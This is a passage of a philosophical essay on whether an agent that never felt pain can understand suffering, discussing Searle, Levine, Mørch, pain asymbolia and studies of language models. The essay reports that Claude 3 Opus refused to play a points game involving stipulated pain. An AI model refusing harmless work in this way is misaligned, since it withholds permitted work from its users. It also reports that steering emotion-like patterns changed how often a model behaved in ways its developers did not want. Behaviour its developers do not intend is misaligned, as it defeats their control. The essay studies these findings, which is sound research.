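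In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to decide which ones to pass back. He does not know that the symbols coming in are questions about a story and that the ones he passes back are answers to them. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand any Chinese.

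His target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the argument roughly like this:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without thereby coming to understand Chinese.
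3. So strong AI is false.

Searle grants that understanding comes in degrees. He understands French less well than English, and German less well than French. But he doesn't understand Chinese at all, and he thinks the computer's understanding is also zero.

If this is right, a computer that merely runs a program understands "hamburger" no better than "agony". It would have the cook's record only the way a filing cabinet does, without knowing any of the facts, so it could not be the informed agent. Being artificial would not by itself rule an agent out. Searle says that our brains are machines that think, and he allows that people might build another machine with the same causal powers. Such a machine could be an informed agent, but his argument leaves open whether it would understand suffering.

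The most common reply to Searle is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the symbols and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and still not understand Chinese. A critic in The New York Review of Books complains that Searle keeps missing the point that the whole system has powers its parts lack, just as a person understands English and his brain does not. Parts can also do things that the whole person cannot. Jack Copeland points out that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve one on paper. Something in Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese even if he does not.

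David Cole points out that if people outside the room ask in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the replies will not describe Searle. He concludes that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to a distinct mind, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is irrelevant. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet, sees no light, and takes this to refute the theory that light is electromagnetic. These replies weaken the inference from Searle's ignorance to the claim that nothing in the room understands Chinese. They do not show that something does, and Searle complains that defenders of the systems reply just assume it.

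Other critics agree that the room understands nothing but think that a computer with a body might, since most people know what a hamburger is from having seen, cooked or eaten one. Searle replies that if the room had a camera, the camera's output would reach him as more meaningless symbols. Jerry Fodor thought Searle's reply showed only that a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of connection between a word and the world. He thought there could still be a right kind, but admitted that nobody knows what it is.

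For pain, the kind of causal connection matters. A robot that watches the cook is causally connected to his pain through his cries and flinches. That may be enough for its word "pain" to refer to pain, as Irene's did before her cure. But most people also connect the word with pain they have felt themselves, which a camera cannot give the robot.

Searle also considers a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagines the man in the room running it by operating water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. He says neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to produce understanding. Zenon Pylyshyn imagined replacing the cells of someone's brain with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. She would go on talking exactly as before, but on Searle's view she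 would eventually stop meaning anything by what she said. It is hard to say when this would happen, or how she or anyone else could notice.

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* claims that large language models have fatally undermined the Chinese room argument. Good answers alone cannot undermine the argument, because Searle granted from the start that the room's answers were perfect. One objection is that we have only other people's behaviour to go by, so why should we credit them with understanding? Searle replied that his argument is about what we credit them with, not how we know they have it. By 2010 he was describing the argument as one about consciousness, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original version does not directly support this change.

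### Whether understanding requires consciousness

For many people, the question of whether an artificial agent can understand suffering may really be about consciousness. Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) argue in *Do Zombies Understand?* that researchers who disagree about whether language models understand text often mean different things by "understand". The title refers to philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no experiences. A zombie that stepped on a nail would cry out but feel no pain.

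Goldstein and Stanovsky imagine a chatbot called Z, whose code and training data anyone can inspect. Z does better than humans on every language test anyone will ever devise but, like a zombie, apparently experiences nothing. They ask whether Z understands.

Readers who answer yes mean what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which a system has if it performs a task at least as well as a human expert. This fits the way AI researchers have treated one task after another, such as chess and then Go, as a test of understanding, and moved on once machines mastered it. Z fails no such test, so readers who answer no must require something else. Goldstein and Stanovsky think these readers also require consciousness, and they define conscious understanding as functional understanding in a system that has experiences. They find the same requirement in a passage that Alan Turing quoted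 in 1950 from Geoffrey Jefferson, who said that no machine could feel "grief when its valves fuse". Goldstein and Stanovsky do not say which definition is correct.

One might object that whether Z understands depends on how it works, not on whether it is conscious. If Z looked up its answers in a table, it would not understand them. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that Z could not work this way, because there are infinitely many meaningful texts and its hardware can store only finitely many answers. But this rules out only lookup tables, not other mechanisms that might produce answers without understanding. A critic can still insist that a system must produce its answers by grasping how things depend on one another. So consciousness probably explains many of these disagreements, but not all.

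The ambiguity of "understand" seems to explain much of the disagreement about the cook. People who say the agent understands his suffering, because it can predict and explain it, may not be contradicting people who say it doesn't, because it feels nothing. Goldstein and Stanovsky suggest that disputes about whether machines can have empathy arise from the same ambiguity. Under Bailey's definition of empathy, Z has none, however well it comforts people, because it has no emotions to bring to anything it imagines.

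Neither of their two definitions requires a system to have felt pain in order to understand it. Conscious understanding, as they define it, requires only that the system have some kind of experience. A machine that had never felt pain would consciously understand the cook's pain if it experienced colours and matched the best burn specialists. Anyone who thinks that only those who have felt pain can understand it needs a stricter definition, which requires the right kind of experience. By that definition, Irene did not understand burns before she touched the stove, although she could already explain as much about them as she could afterwards.

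## What language models learn about pain from text

Language models are the closest existing thing to the informed agent. They were trained on a large share of what people have written about pain, from burn-care manuals to diaries, and they have no human body. But they have far less information than the informed agent. If the cook asked one for help, it would have only what he typed and what it had learned from other people's writing, without any data on the activity of every nerve fibre in his arm.

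We can therefore learn more from these models' successes than from their failures. If a model can learn some truth about pain from text alone, an agent with every third-person fact could learn it too. A model may fail because nobody wrote the relevant fact down, or because it was too small or too old to use that fact, but neither limitation would apply to the informed agent.

### How text carries the structure of an experience

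Language models learn from text roughly as *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024) describes. The model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It predicts each token from the ones before it, and training adjusts the model's numbers to improve its predictions. Words that people use in similar ways, such as "king" and "queen", end up with similar lists.

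Words for pain presumably behave in the same way. People write about snatching a hand away from a stove or a jet of steam, but not from a cramp. They write about taking an aspirin for a headache and calling an ambulance for a kidney stone. A model predicts such sentences better if it treats burns and scalds as similar, distinguishes both from cramps, and ranks kidney stones as more severe than headaches. So it could learn which pains are alike and which are worse even if no sentence in its training text compared them.

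### Predicting what people perceive

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested this idea on pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023). They imagine explorers on a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only an archive of text, and ask how much the explorers could learn about how the inhabitants perceived their world.

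The researchers asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar two things were, such as two colours or two musical notes. The models got only written descriptions. A colour, for example, appeared as the code web designers use for it. Each prompt also included people's ratings of three other pairs as examples. The researchers averaged ten ratings of each pair and correlated the averages with human judgements, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none.

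The best model's correlation with human judgements was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for both loudness and colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that makes a flute sound different from a violin. A low figure does not always mean that the model did badly, since even two halves of the group of human listeners correlated at only 0.46 in their judgements of consonants.

The researchers used a statistical method to map GPT-4's colour ratings and got the familiar colour wheel. The models also learned from text to rate notes an octave apart as especially alike, as Western listeners do, although the notes in between are closer in frequency. GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings, so the models may have learned this from music theory rather than from remarks about how notes sound.

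The results do not cover pain. If they carry over to it, a model could predict that people will find a burn more like a scald than like a cramp, which would be prediction, the first of the six meanings of understanding. The results also support Michael Tye's reply to Janet Levin, which works only if someone can learn how colours resemble one another without seeing them. It seems that a machine can do this, and can do the same for notes. Knowing all the resemblances would amount to knowing what red is like only if there is no more to red than its place among the other colours. Jackson's original argument assumes that there is more.

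The results were less encouraging in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language* (Lee and Lim, 2024), which tested models on ten sorting tasks about how language looks or sounds. In each task, the model saw examples from two groups and had to place a new one in the right group. In one task, everything in the first group ended with a punctuation mark, and in another, the words in the first group rhymed. Six text-only models averaged between 45% and 60% correct, where guessing would give 50%. More examples hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step generally made them worse. One model put a phrase about a kangaroo in a park into the wrong group because it associated parks with tranquillity, when it should have sorted the phrase by the full stop at the end.

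Lee and Lim compare the models to Mary and argue that this kind of knowledge depends on the senses. But a few lines of ordinary code, which has no senses, can check whether a sentence ends with a full stop. The models may have done poorly because they receive text as tokens, not letters. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, did much better, and Lee and Lim could not explain why. In their most useful example for our purposes, a model correctly described the capital letter H as two upright lines joined by a bar in the middle, then answered that its top half does not mirror its bottom half. The model could not use its own description, so it fell short of understanding in the second sense, explanation.

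### What models recover without senses

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini, rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and compared the results with ratings from two large surveys of people. Seven scales covered general qualities, such as how good or bad a thing is, or how exciting. Five covered movements of the body. The other six measured how far people experience a thing through a particular sense. They included interoception, the sense of what is going on inside one's own body, which brought the study nearer to pain.

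The models did best on the general qualities. When GPT-3.5 rated how good or bad things are, its ratings correlated at 0.90 with people's. Xu and colleagues also checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons for general qualities, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. They conclude that a good deal of sensory and bodily experience seems essential to having human concepts.

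The figures for interoception don't fit this conclusion very well. GPT-3.5, PaLM and Gemini fell far short of the agreement between people, by about 1.8, 3.5 and 4.1 standard deviations. GPT-4 fell short by only 0.1, though it had no body either. It had learned from images as well as text, but so had Gemini, which did worst. The shortfall on inner sensations therefore seems to have depended more on the model than on the lack of a body. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) likewise found that larger models gave more humanlike ratings of the sensory side of words, although every model tested still differed from people more than people differed from each other.

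All these ratings test how well the models predict human judgments. For example, the models were told to rate how exciting human beings find each word. A model that gives "agony" the lowest possible score for goodness has correctly predicted what people will say about agony. That is evidence that the model knows people regard agony as bad, which is different from knowing that agony is bad.

A rating scale also prompts the model, because asking how strongly people feel grief inside their bodies suggests that bodies might be relevant. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which participants list the properties of abstract concepts. Across 21 models, it found a large and consistent gap between what models and people associate with these concepts. Earlier research it cites found that people rely more on inner bodily sensations for emotions than for other abstract concepts. The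 models may still contain this information, since the paper also found features inside Google's Gemma models that correspond to sensations and inner states. They would then resemble a person who knows that grief can tighten the chest but never thinks of it when someone is grieving.

### Estimating how much patients hurt

In *Exploring the Capacity of Large Language Models to Assess the Chronic Pain*, Amidei, Nieto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 read texts by 43 people with fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread chronic pain. The patients had written in Spanish about their pain and its effect on their lives. GPT-4 scored the severity of each person's pain and suffering from 0 to 10. A psychologist and a physiotherapist who specialized in pain had already scored the same texts.

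GPT-4's average severity score was 8.1, and the experts' averages were 7.4 and 7.3. The patients had also filled in a questionnaire about how the illness had affected them over the past week. GPT-4's scores correlated with the questionnaire at 0.36 or 0.43, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers, and the experts' scores correlated at 0.41. GPT-4 did about as well as the experts by this measure, though neither did very well.

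GPT-4's agreement with the experts was also modest. Its scores typically differed from their average by about 1.2 points. Giving every patient the experts' overall average, without reading the texts, would have produced a typical difference of 1.45 points. It rarely gave a score of five or less, so it did not separate milder cases from severe ones as clearly as the experts did.

GPT-4 overestimated pain compared with what two experts said, whereas the emergency nurses in Danziger's account underestimated it compared with what their own patients said. If the experts underestimated pain, as clinicians often do, GPT-4 may have been closer to the truth. The questionnaire can't be used to check this, because it covers physical functioning and other symptoms as well as pain, and uses a different scale. The test also used written accounts, and Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, rated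 written descriptions of painful situations as well as other people did.

A model may also get a pain score right by copying it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) gave invented cases to four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own rating of the pain. Two of the models returned that number every time, a third did so in 83% of its answers, and the fourth in 61%. The researchers removed the ratings from the main study because a model that copies a number will give the same answer whatever the patient's race or sex. GPT-4 may have done something similar with some of the fibromyalgia patients. It scored one of them at 4, citing the patient's own statement that the pain had come down to between 3 and 4.

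Copying the patient's rating is often the right thing to do. The doctors who read about people with sciatica saw the patients' own ratings and gave lower ones. If the cook says eight, a model that answers "eight" avoids their mistake. But copying a number doesn't require understanding, so the answer is hardly evidence of understanding in any of the six senses.

### Trading points against pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) used a game to examine whether a model connects pain with what people do to avoid it, which scores on a scale don't show. The model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told it that its goal was to get as many points as possible and that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. Some prompts rated the pain from 1 to 10, and others described it in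 words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". The pain was only stipulated in the prompts, and nothing in the experiment was meant to cause any.

The researchers ran every version 50 times on each of nine models. Without the threat of pain, all nine chose 3 every time. With the numbered scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points when the threatened pain was weak and gave up a point when it was strong. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. When the prompt described the pain in words, LLaMA 3.1-405b took the points however bad the pain was. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in more than three-quarters of the runs that threatened "extremely intense" pain, and in one reply it wrote, "I will not engage with or encourage acts involving self-harm or pain."

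A second game offered a feeling of pleasure for choosing 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had given up points to avoid strong pain, never gave them up for pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that some of these patterns come from training models to be helpful and harmless. A model trained to avoid anything dangerous may avoid options that contain the word "pain", however mild or severe the pain would be.

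Some animals make similar trade-offs, such as putting up with more cold to get better food, and biologists treat this as some evidence that they feel. Keeling and colleagues do not draw the same conclusion about the models. One argument for feeling in animals is that a trade-off shows an animal combining information from different senses, but the models received everything as text. Another is that behaviour like ours probably has a cause like ours. That argument is stronger for rats, whose brains resemble ours, than for bees, and weaker still for a computer program. A model trained on human writing might also choose as people would without being moved by the prospect of pain. Still, the researchers think it hasty to say that the results are no evidence of feeling, because so little is known about how these models process information.

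They argue that the game is evidence that some models represent how strongly pain of different intensities motivates people. This is understanding in the predictive sense, and perhaps a small part of the explanatory one, since a person's reasons for giving something up depend on how much the alternative would hurt. But the models made some odd mistakes. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain, then went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating". The researchers think it had not registered how strong a word "excruciating" is, which anyone who had understood the cook's transcript would know.

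### Emotion-like states inside a model

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity, as Sofroniew and colleagues did in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), they found patterns of activity that correspond to emotions such as fear and occur across many kinds of text. Related emotions have similar patterns, and the main differences between patterns correspond roughly to how pleasant and how agitated each emotion is. The model represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's.

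When the researchers strengthened or weakened one of these patterns, a technique called steering, they changed the model's preferences and how often it behaved in ways its developers did not want. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Functional Emotion Without Character* treats the study as strong evidence that the model has concepts of emotions, but not that it has complete emotions of its own.

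The patterns for the current speaker's emotions overlap with those that the researchers extracted from stories about other people. This looks a little like mirror matching, the theory that a person starts with her own pain and uses it to understand other people's. The order is probably reversed in a model, because any emotional states it has seem to come from stories about other people.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions part of the evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues used stories that never name the emotion, to show that they had found emotions and not just emotion words. Their example for desperation is a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. Such a story leaves out the word "desperate" but is full of words that often occur near it. *World Properties without World Models* represented each word by a fixed list of numbers that takes no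 account of context, and found that averaging these lists was enough to identify the emotions in new stories. So reading an emotion off a model's activity does not show that the model has learned more than associations between words. The paper tested the method on other stories, since the originals are not public. Its criticism also does not apply to the steering results, because word associations alone would not explain why strengthening a model's representation of "desperate" changes its behaviour.

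If the steering results hold up, they are relevant to the sixth sense of understanding, which is responding to suffering. A state that shapes everything a model writes to the cook would be more than the morphine pump has. To match what his sister has, the state would also have to make the model want his pain to stop for his sake, and changes in preferences and misbehaviour do not show that it does.

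The cook would see only the replies. Lin thinks it natural for people who get a sympathetic answer from a chatbot to believe that it understands pain and cares about them, but calls this an illusion, in which we mistake a model of language for someone who uses it. A comforting reply requires some prediction of which words will help, but it is poor evidence of anything more. If the cook found a message comforting and then thought less of it on learning that a machine had written it, the words would be as well chosen as before, but he would have changed his mind about whether anyone was sorry for him.

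### Whether models are worse placed than Mary

Lin also argues that language models are in a worse position than Jackson's Mary, because she can draw on other experiences to understand colour. Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, formed her own idea of colours from touch and smell, and wrote that pink made her think of "a baby's cheek, or a gentle southern breeze". According to Lin, a model can't do this because it has no experiences at all.

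Nobody has established Lin's premise that models experience nothing. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) found that several open-weight models deny being sentient, and that tests of their internal activity gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful. But a model could be sincere, in whatever sense a model can be, and still be wrong. The premise is still reasonable to work with, since most people who write about the subject either accept it or leave it open.

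If we grant it, how much worse off a model is than Mary depends on how much her other experiences help her. In Jackson's story, she has seen black, white and grey, and has smelled, tasted and touched things all her life, yet she still learns something when she first sees red. If no amount of such experience could have taught her what red is like, a model without any is no further from knowing than she was. Lin's argument therefore needs something like Amy Kind's view that people can imagine new experiences by altering old ones, which would give Mary a starting point that the model lacks.

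The argument is stronger for suffering than for colour. Mary has presumably been bored and lonely in her room, and perhaps frightened of never getting out. She could use those feelings to understand much of what the cook is going through at night, even if she had never been burned. A model that feels nothing could not do this at all. It is like the agent that has never felt anything, not like Irene or Paul. More training text might fill many of the gaps in what the model knows, but it would not change this.

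The experiments give Lin less support on predicting and explaining suffering than on knowing what it is like. GPT-4 came close to matching people on inner sensations, and it judged patients' accounts about as well as two specialists did. Experience can even be a handicap in such tasks, since Paul has memories of his own burns, which a model lacks, and they could mislead him about the cook's.

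## What an explanation of pain delivers and what it leaves out

People who ask why the cook is in pain may want different answers. A fire investigator wants to know how the oil spilled, and a medical student wants to know how a burned palm makes a man cry out. His sister may ask why he pulls his hand away from a nurse who is trying to help him. A philosopher may ask why damaged nerves should feel like that, or like anything at all. The cook himself may want a justification, and ask what he did to deserve this or what good could come of it.

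The informed agent can answer the investigator and the student as fully as anyone could. It knows that the pan had a loose handle, and that chemicals from the damaged skin make nearby nerve endings fire at a light touch. It also knows what would have happened if the handle had been secure or the oil cooler. For the sister, it can trace the signals from the cook's hand to his brain and back to the muscles of his arm. But philosophers dispute whether this fully explains why he pulls away, and whether any account of this kind explains how the burn feels. An account of causes also doesn't settle whether anything justifies the cook's pain. The agent can list what everyone wanted and what came of the injury, but the cook would still have to ask whether any of that makes the pain acceptable.

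### Levine's explanatory gap

Joseph Levine's *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) compares the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre that carries signals of damage. Philosophers use C-fibres as a stand-in for whatever the physical basis of pain turns out to be.

Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever makes mercury expand, makes some gases rise and feels warm on the skin. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could do these things, and Levine thinks this leaves nothing about heat to explain except the sensation of warmth. Identifying pain with the firing of C-fibres similarly explains how pain does what it does. When a nail enters the skin, it excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. But we also think of pain as something that feels a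 certain way, and nothing about the firing of C-fibres explains why it feels that way rather than another. Levine calls this an explanatory gap.

More neuroscience would not obviously help, because the puzzle arises again for every brain process and every sensation, as Polger and Sufka observe. Saying that pain is whatever state does a certain job in the mind doesn't help either. Levine thinks we could still ask why a state that does that job should feel the way pain does. Ned Block imagined the whole population of China organized to do that job together, and it seems quite possible that nothing would be in pain as a result.

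Every explanation relies on some fact that is itself unexplained. Levine accepts the gravitational constant as a brute fact because, he says, he has been told that it does not follow from any more basic law. He is less willing to accept a brute fact about pain, because only highly organized physical systems have minds, and a materialist should expect what happens in such systems to follow from something more basic.

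Saul Kripke had used similar considerations to argue that pain and the firing of C-fibres are different things, but Levine thinks the gap is only a problem for materialism, not a refutation of it. According to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work is less sympathetic to materialism and has moved toward strong emergentism, the view that some features of complex systems do not follow from the features of their parts.

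Many physicalists reply that identities need no further explanation. Someone who learns that Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens may ask why he used two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. Similarly, Papineau writes in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap* that once we know water is H2O, we don't ask why there is water wherever there is H2O. But he notes that pain seems different. Even with good evidence that pain is the firing of C-fibres, we would still want to know why that firing feels as it does.

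A physicalist can say that we want to know this only because we still half believe that pain and the firing are two things. Phenomenal concepts would help explain why that belief is so hard to give up. I think this shows that the gap may lie in our thinking and not in the world. But it does not give the explanation Levine wanted, and he says that a materialist can always just insist on the identity.

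People who have felt pain face this gap too. The cook has felt the burn but doesn't know why C-fibre activity feels like that, and neither does Irene after her cure. So the gap is no reason to think that the informed agent understands pain less well than people do.

Levine imagines aliens who behave as we do when we are in pain, but whose nervous systems are hydraulic and use "D-valves" where ours use C-fibres. Pain might be only the firing of C-fibres, or the opening of D-valves might also be pain, and Levine cannot see what evidence would settle which is true. If he is right, an agent could know everything about how the aliens work and still not know whether they feel pain.

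### What Mary and Maya learn from their first pain

Burning her hand did not teach Irene why nerves produce feelings, but it may have taught her why people try to escape from pain. Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, builds an argument against physicalism on this idea. All physical facts, she says, are knowable without having any particular experience. Some explanatory facts are not, so some facts are not physical. Most of her paper defends the claim about explanatory facts, as follows:

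1. No physical knowledge explains a regularity in a way that raises no further "why?", or predicts one without induction, which means generalizing from observed cases.
2. Some knowledge of what experiences are like does both.
3. Knowledge that does both is knowledge of explanatory facts.
4. So some explanatory facts are not knowable without experience.

She supports premise 1 by arguing that physical explanations always end in something unexplained. Chemistry explains some laws of physiology, and physics explains some laws of chemistry, but we have no explanation for why the basic laws of physics hold. A deeper theory, such as string theory, would have unexplained laws of its own. Physicists can also imagine the basic laws being different, and they discovered the actual laws by observation.

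For premise 2, she needs a regularity that experience explains better. She proposes that pain makes everyone who feels it try to avoid it, whether or not they succeed, unless something interferes. She thinks nobody puts up with pain for no reason. A man who scrubs out his own wound does it to prevent worse pain later, and a masochist gets pleasure along with the pain. The regularity doesn't depend on people thinking that pain is dangerous, since they take painkillers for headaches they know are harmless.

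Mørch's Mary is in the same position as Irene, and she also burns her hand. Mørch thinks Mary would then understand why people try to avoid pain: it feels like this. If someone asked her why people would try to avoid something that feels like this, she could only attend to the feeling again, and that would be a sufficient answer.

Maya has never felt pain either, but she has had little education and does not know that people avoid it. She steps on a sharp nail, and it feels horrible. According to Mørch, she can predict at once that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling in future, although she has observed only one case. In a variation, Maya is so keen to study pain that she holds on to an electrified wire until someone turns off the current. She never sees herself try to escape, yet she can tell that she would have tried if she had been less curious.

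Mørch's defence of premise 3 answers the suspicion that Mary and Maya only feel as if they understand. If pain has some effect because of how it feels, she finds it inconceivable that the effect is to make us want more of it. By contrast, we can imagine billiard balls passing through one another, even if we suppose that they have powers of some kind. She does not think her claim about pain depends on defining it as "what people avoid", because we can think of pain simply as "what feels like this", and it still seems inconceivable that it should attract us by its feel alone. So pain appears to have a power to repel us, and Mørch holds that we should trust appearances unless we have a reason not to.

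Mørch thinks this blocks the usual physicalist replies. David Lewis counted prediction among the abilities that experience gives us. Someone who knows what Vegemite tastes like can predict whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. A physicalist could add that evolution might have given us an inborn tendency to expect pain to repel people, much as infants seem to expect that objects do not act on one another from a distance. Mørch replies that such a tendency might explain Maya's prediction, but not why avoiding pain makes sense to Mary. Even if we are born expecting objects not to act at a distance, we can easily conceive of them doing so, and on reflection we find no reason why they couldn't. Mørch also doesn't see why phenomenal concepts, a new way of thinking about the same nerve signals, should explain more than the old way did.

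A more direct objection is that physical properties are powers too. Some philosophers hold that negative charge just is the power to repel other negative charges and attract positive ones. If so, we don't need to ask why electrons repel one another, since something that didn't repel electrons wouldn't be negatively charged. Mørch replies that this explanation works only by definition. If we define solidity as the power to keep other solid things out, then solid things can't pass through one another. But if we point at a table and think of its solidity only as "that property", we can imagine one table passing through another. She says we can think of pain in the same way, only as "that feeling", and still understand why it has the effects it does.

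One could answer that other powers seem arbitrary to us because pain's is the only one we know from the inside. On this view, charge may have a nature that would make repulsion just as intelligible if we could know it. But physics doesn't describe any such nature, so defending matter's explanatory powers this way means accepting that physics can't tell us everything about matter. Mørch would not mind this, because she thinks her argument fits well with Russellian monism, the view that physics describes only how things are related and that experiences, or something akin to them, may be what stands in those relations.

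The weak point in Mørch's argument is that it relies on how pain seems to us. She allows that a physicalist can consistently say that pain only seems to explain why we avoid it, but she asks for a reason that doesn't just assume physicalism. Jackson's later argument suggests such a reason. If Mary's new conviction has purely physical causes, she would have it whether or not the feeling of pain had any power of its own.

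### Pain asymbolia

People with pain asymbolia seem to refute Mørch's regularity, because they report pain, sometimes intense pain, and don't try to avoid it. Gerrans quotes Schilder and Stengel's classic description of a woman who hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm back with any force or tried to get away from the investigator. A later report describes six patients with no basic loss of sensation. None withdrew from painful stimuli anywhere on the body or from threatening gestures, and five did not react to verbal threats either. The patients seemed unconcerned about this and unable to learn to protect themselves. Paul, who was born insensitive to pain, doesn't pull away either, but he reports no pain.

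The usual explanation is that the brain processes the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness along different pathways, and that only the pathway for sensation still works in these patients. Colin Klein proposed instead that the patients have lost the sense that the pain is theirs. People with depersonalization, a feeling of detachment from oneself, say similar things. One said that when part of their body hurt, it felt like somebody else's pain.

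Two findings count against the usual explanation. First, lobotomy patients, who are also indifferent to their pain, flinched from a painful stimulus as much as before the operation, and often more. So losing the distress does not by itself remove the reaction. Second, asymbolia follows damage to the back part of the insula, whereas researchers associate distress with the front part. Gerrans tries to combine the two explanations. He suggests that the brain keeps a model of the self as the thing that is hurt and has to respond, and that asymbolia and depersonalization are disturbances at different levels of this model.

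Mørch follows the philosopher Nikola Grahek, who accepts the patients' reports and concludes that ordinary pain has two parts, a sensation and a feeling of unpleasantness. People with the opposite condition reportedly feel something unpleasant that they can't describe any further. Mørch replies that since ordinary pain has both parts, pain in asymbolia feels different from it. She restricts her regularity to ordinary pain and says there is no evidence that anyone feels the unpleasantness without trying to avoid it. This restriction does not make her claim true by definition, because we can identify unpleasantness by how it feels.

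Her reply works if asymbolia is a loss of unpleasantness, but less well if Klein is right that the patients' pain has changed only in no longer seeming to be theirs. She would then have to add the condition that people try to avoid pain that feels like their own. She already allows for one condition, since a paralysed man who is sure nothing will help may stop trying to escape. With each added condition, it becomes less obvious that a single burn could teach Mary the whole explanation. The lobotomy patients are less of a problem for her, because flinching is automatic and her claim is about trying to avoid pain.

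If Grahek is right that pain has two parts, a person might understand why people avoid pain without ever having felt any. Unpleasantness is the part that explains avoidance, and most people who have never felt pain have felt something unpleasant. Paul enjoyed holding his hands against the hot glass, but he knows from grief what it is like to want a feeling to stop. An agent that had felt nausea might also understand why people avoid burns, if nausea and burns are unpleasant in the same way.

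An agent that had never felt anything would know only that pain repels people, as it knows that electrons repel one another. It would still understand how the cook's behaviour depends on other things. But if Mørch is right, the cook's desire to escape would seem as arbitrary to it as the strength of gravity, so it couldn't explain why he wants to escape, though most small children can.

### Explaining a cruel act and excusing it

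Suppose again that a rival threw the oil. The agent can explain this too. The rival was deep in debt, had been drinking, and had just read a glowing review of the cook's restaurant. None of this excuses him. If he had thought the pan held cold water, he would be less to blame, and so at least partly excused. If he had thrown the oil to stop the cook from stabbing a waiter, he might even have been justified. So an explanation of a harmful act may include an excuse or a justification, but it need not.

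Primo Levi, an Italian chemist and writer who survived Auschwitz, thought that understanding came close to justification. Readers had asked him how to explain the Nazis' hatred of the Jews. In *Primo Levi's Heartbreaking, Heroic Answers to the Most Common Questions*, he goes through the usual explanations, including centuries of religious intolerance, German nationalism and the need for a scapegoat, and finds them out of proportion to what happened. He writes that perhaps one cannot understand it, and moreover that one must not, "because to understand is almost to justify".

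Levi uses "understanding" someone to mean putting oneself in his place and identifying with him. This resembles what Collingwood called re-enacting another person's thoughts, and it requires much more than knowing what caused an act. Levi still insists on knowing the causes, since what happened could happen again. In another translation, which Hauskeller (2013) quotes in *Primo Levi on (Not) Understanding the Holocaust*, he adds that we can and must understand where the hatred came from. He would therefore not object to the agent's account of the rival's debts and drinking.

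If people could not identify with the killers, their understanding would be limited. Levi says that no normal human being will ever identify with Hitler or Eichmann. But he also says that most of those who carried out the orders were ordinary men, not monsters, which makes it easier to believe that someone could imagine being one of them. The historian Christopher Browning thinks he can imagine this. In *Ordinary Men*, his book about a German police battalion that took part in murdering Jews in Poland, he writes that in the same situation he could have been "either a killer or an evader".

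The objection that we must not identify with the killers is a moral one. Hauskeller once rejected it, arguing that people who refuse to understand a crime cannot prevent the next one. After reading Levi, he was less sure. He now thinks Levi is defending an idea of humanity that has no room for such acts. A reader of his post complained that setting ourselves apart from the killers is arrogant and dangerous. Hauskeller replied that Levi knows his own conscience could fail too, and uses "human" as a title people have to live up to. On this reading, Levi refuses to treat mass murder as one more thing that people understandably do, and no discovery about the killers' minds would change his refusal.

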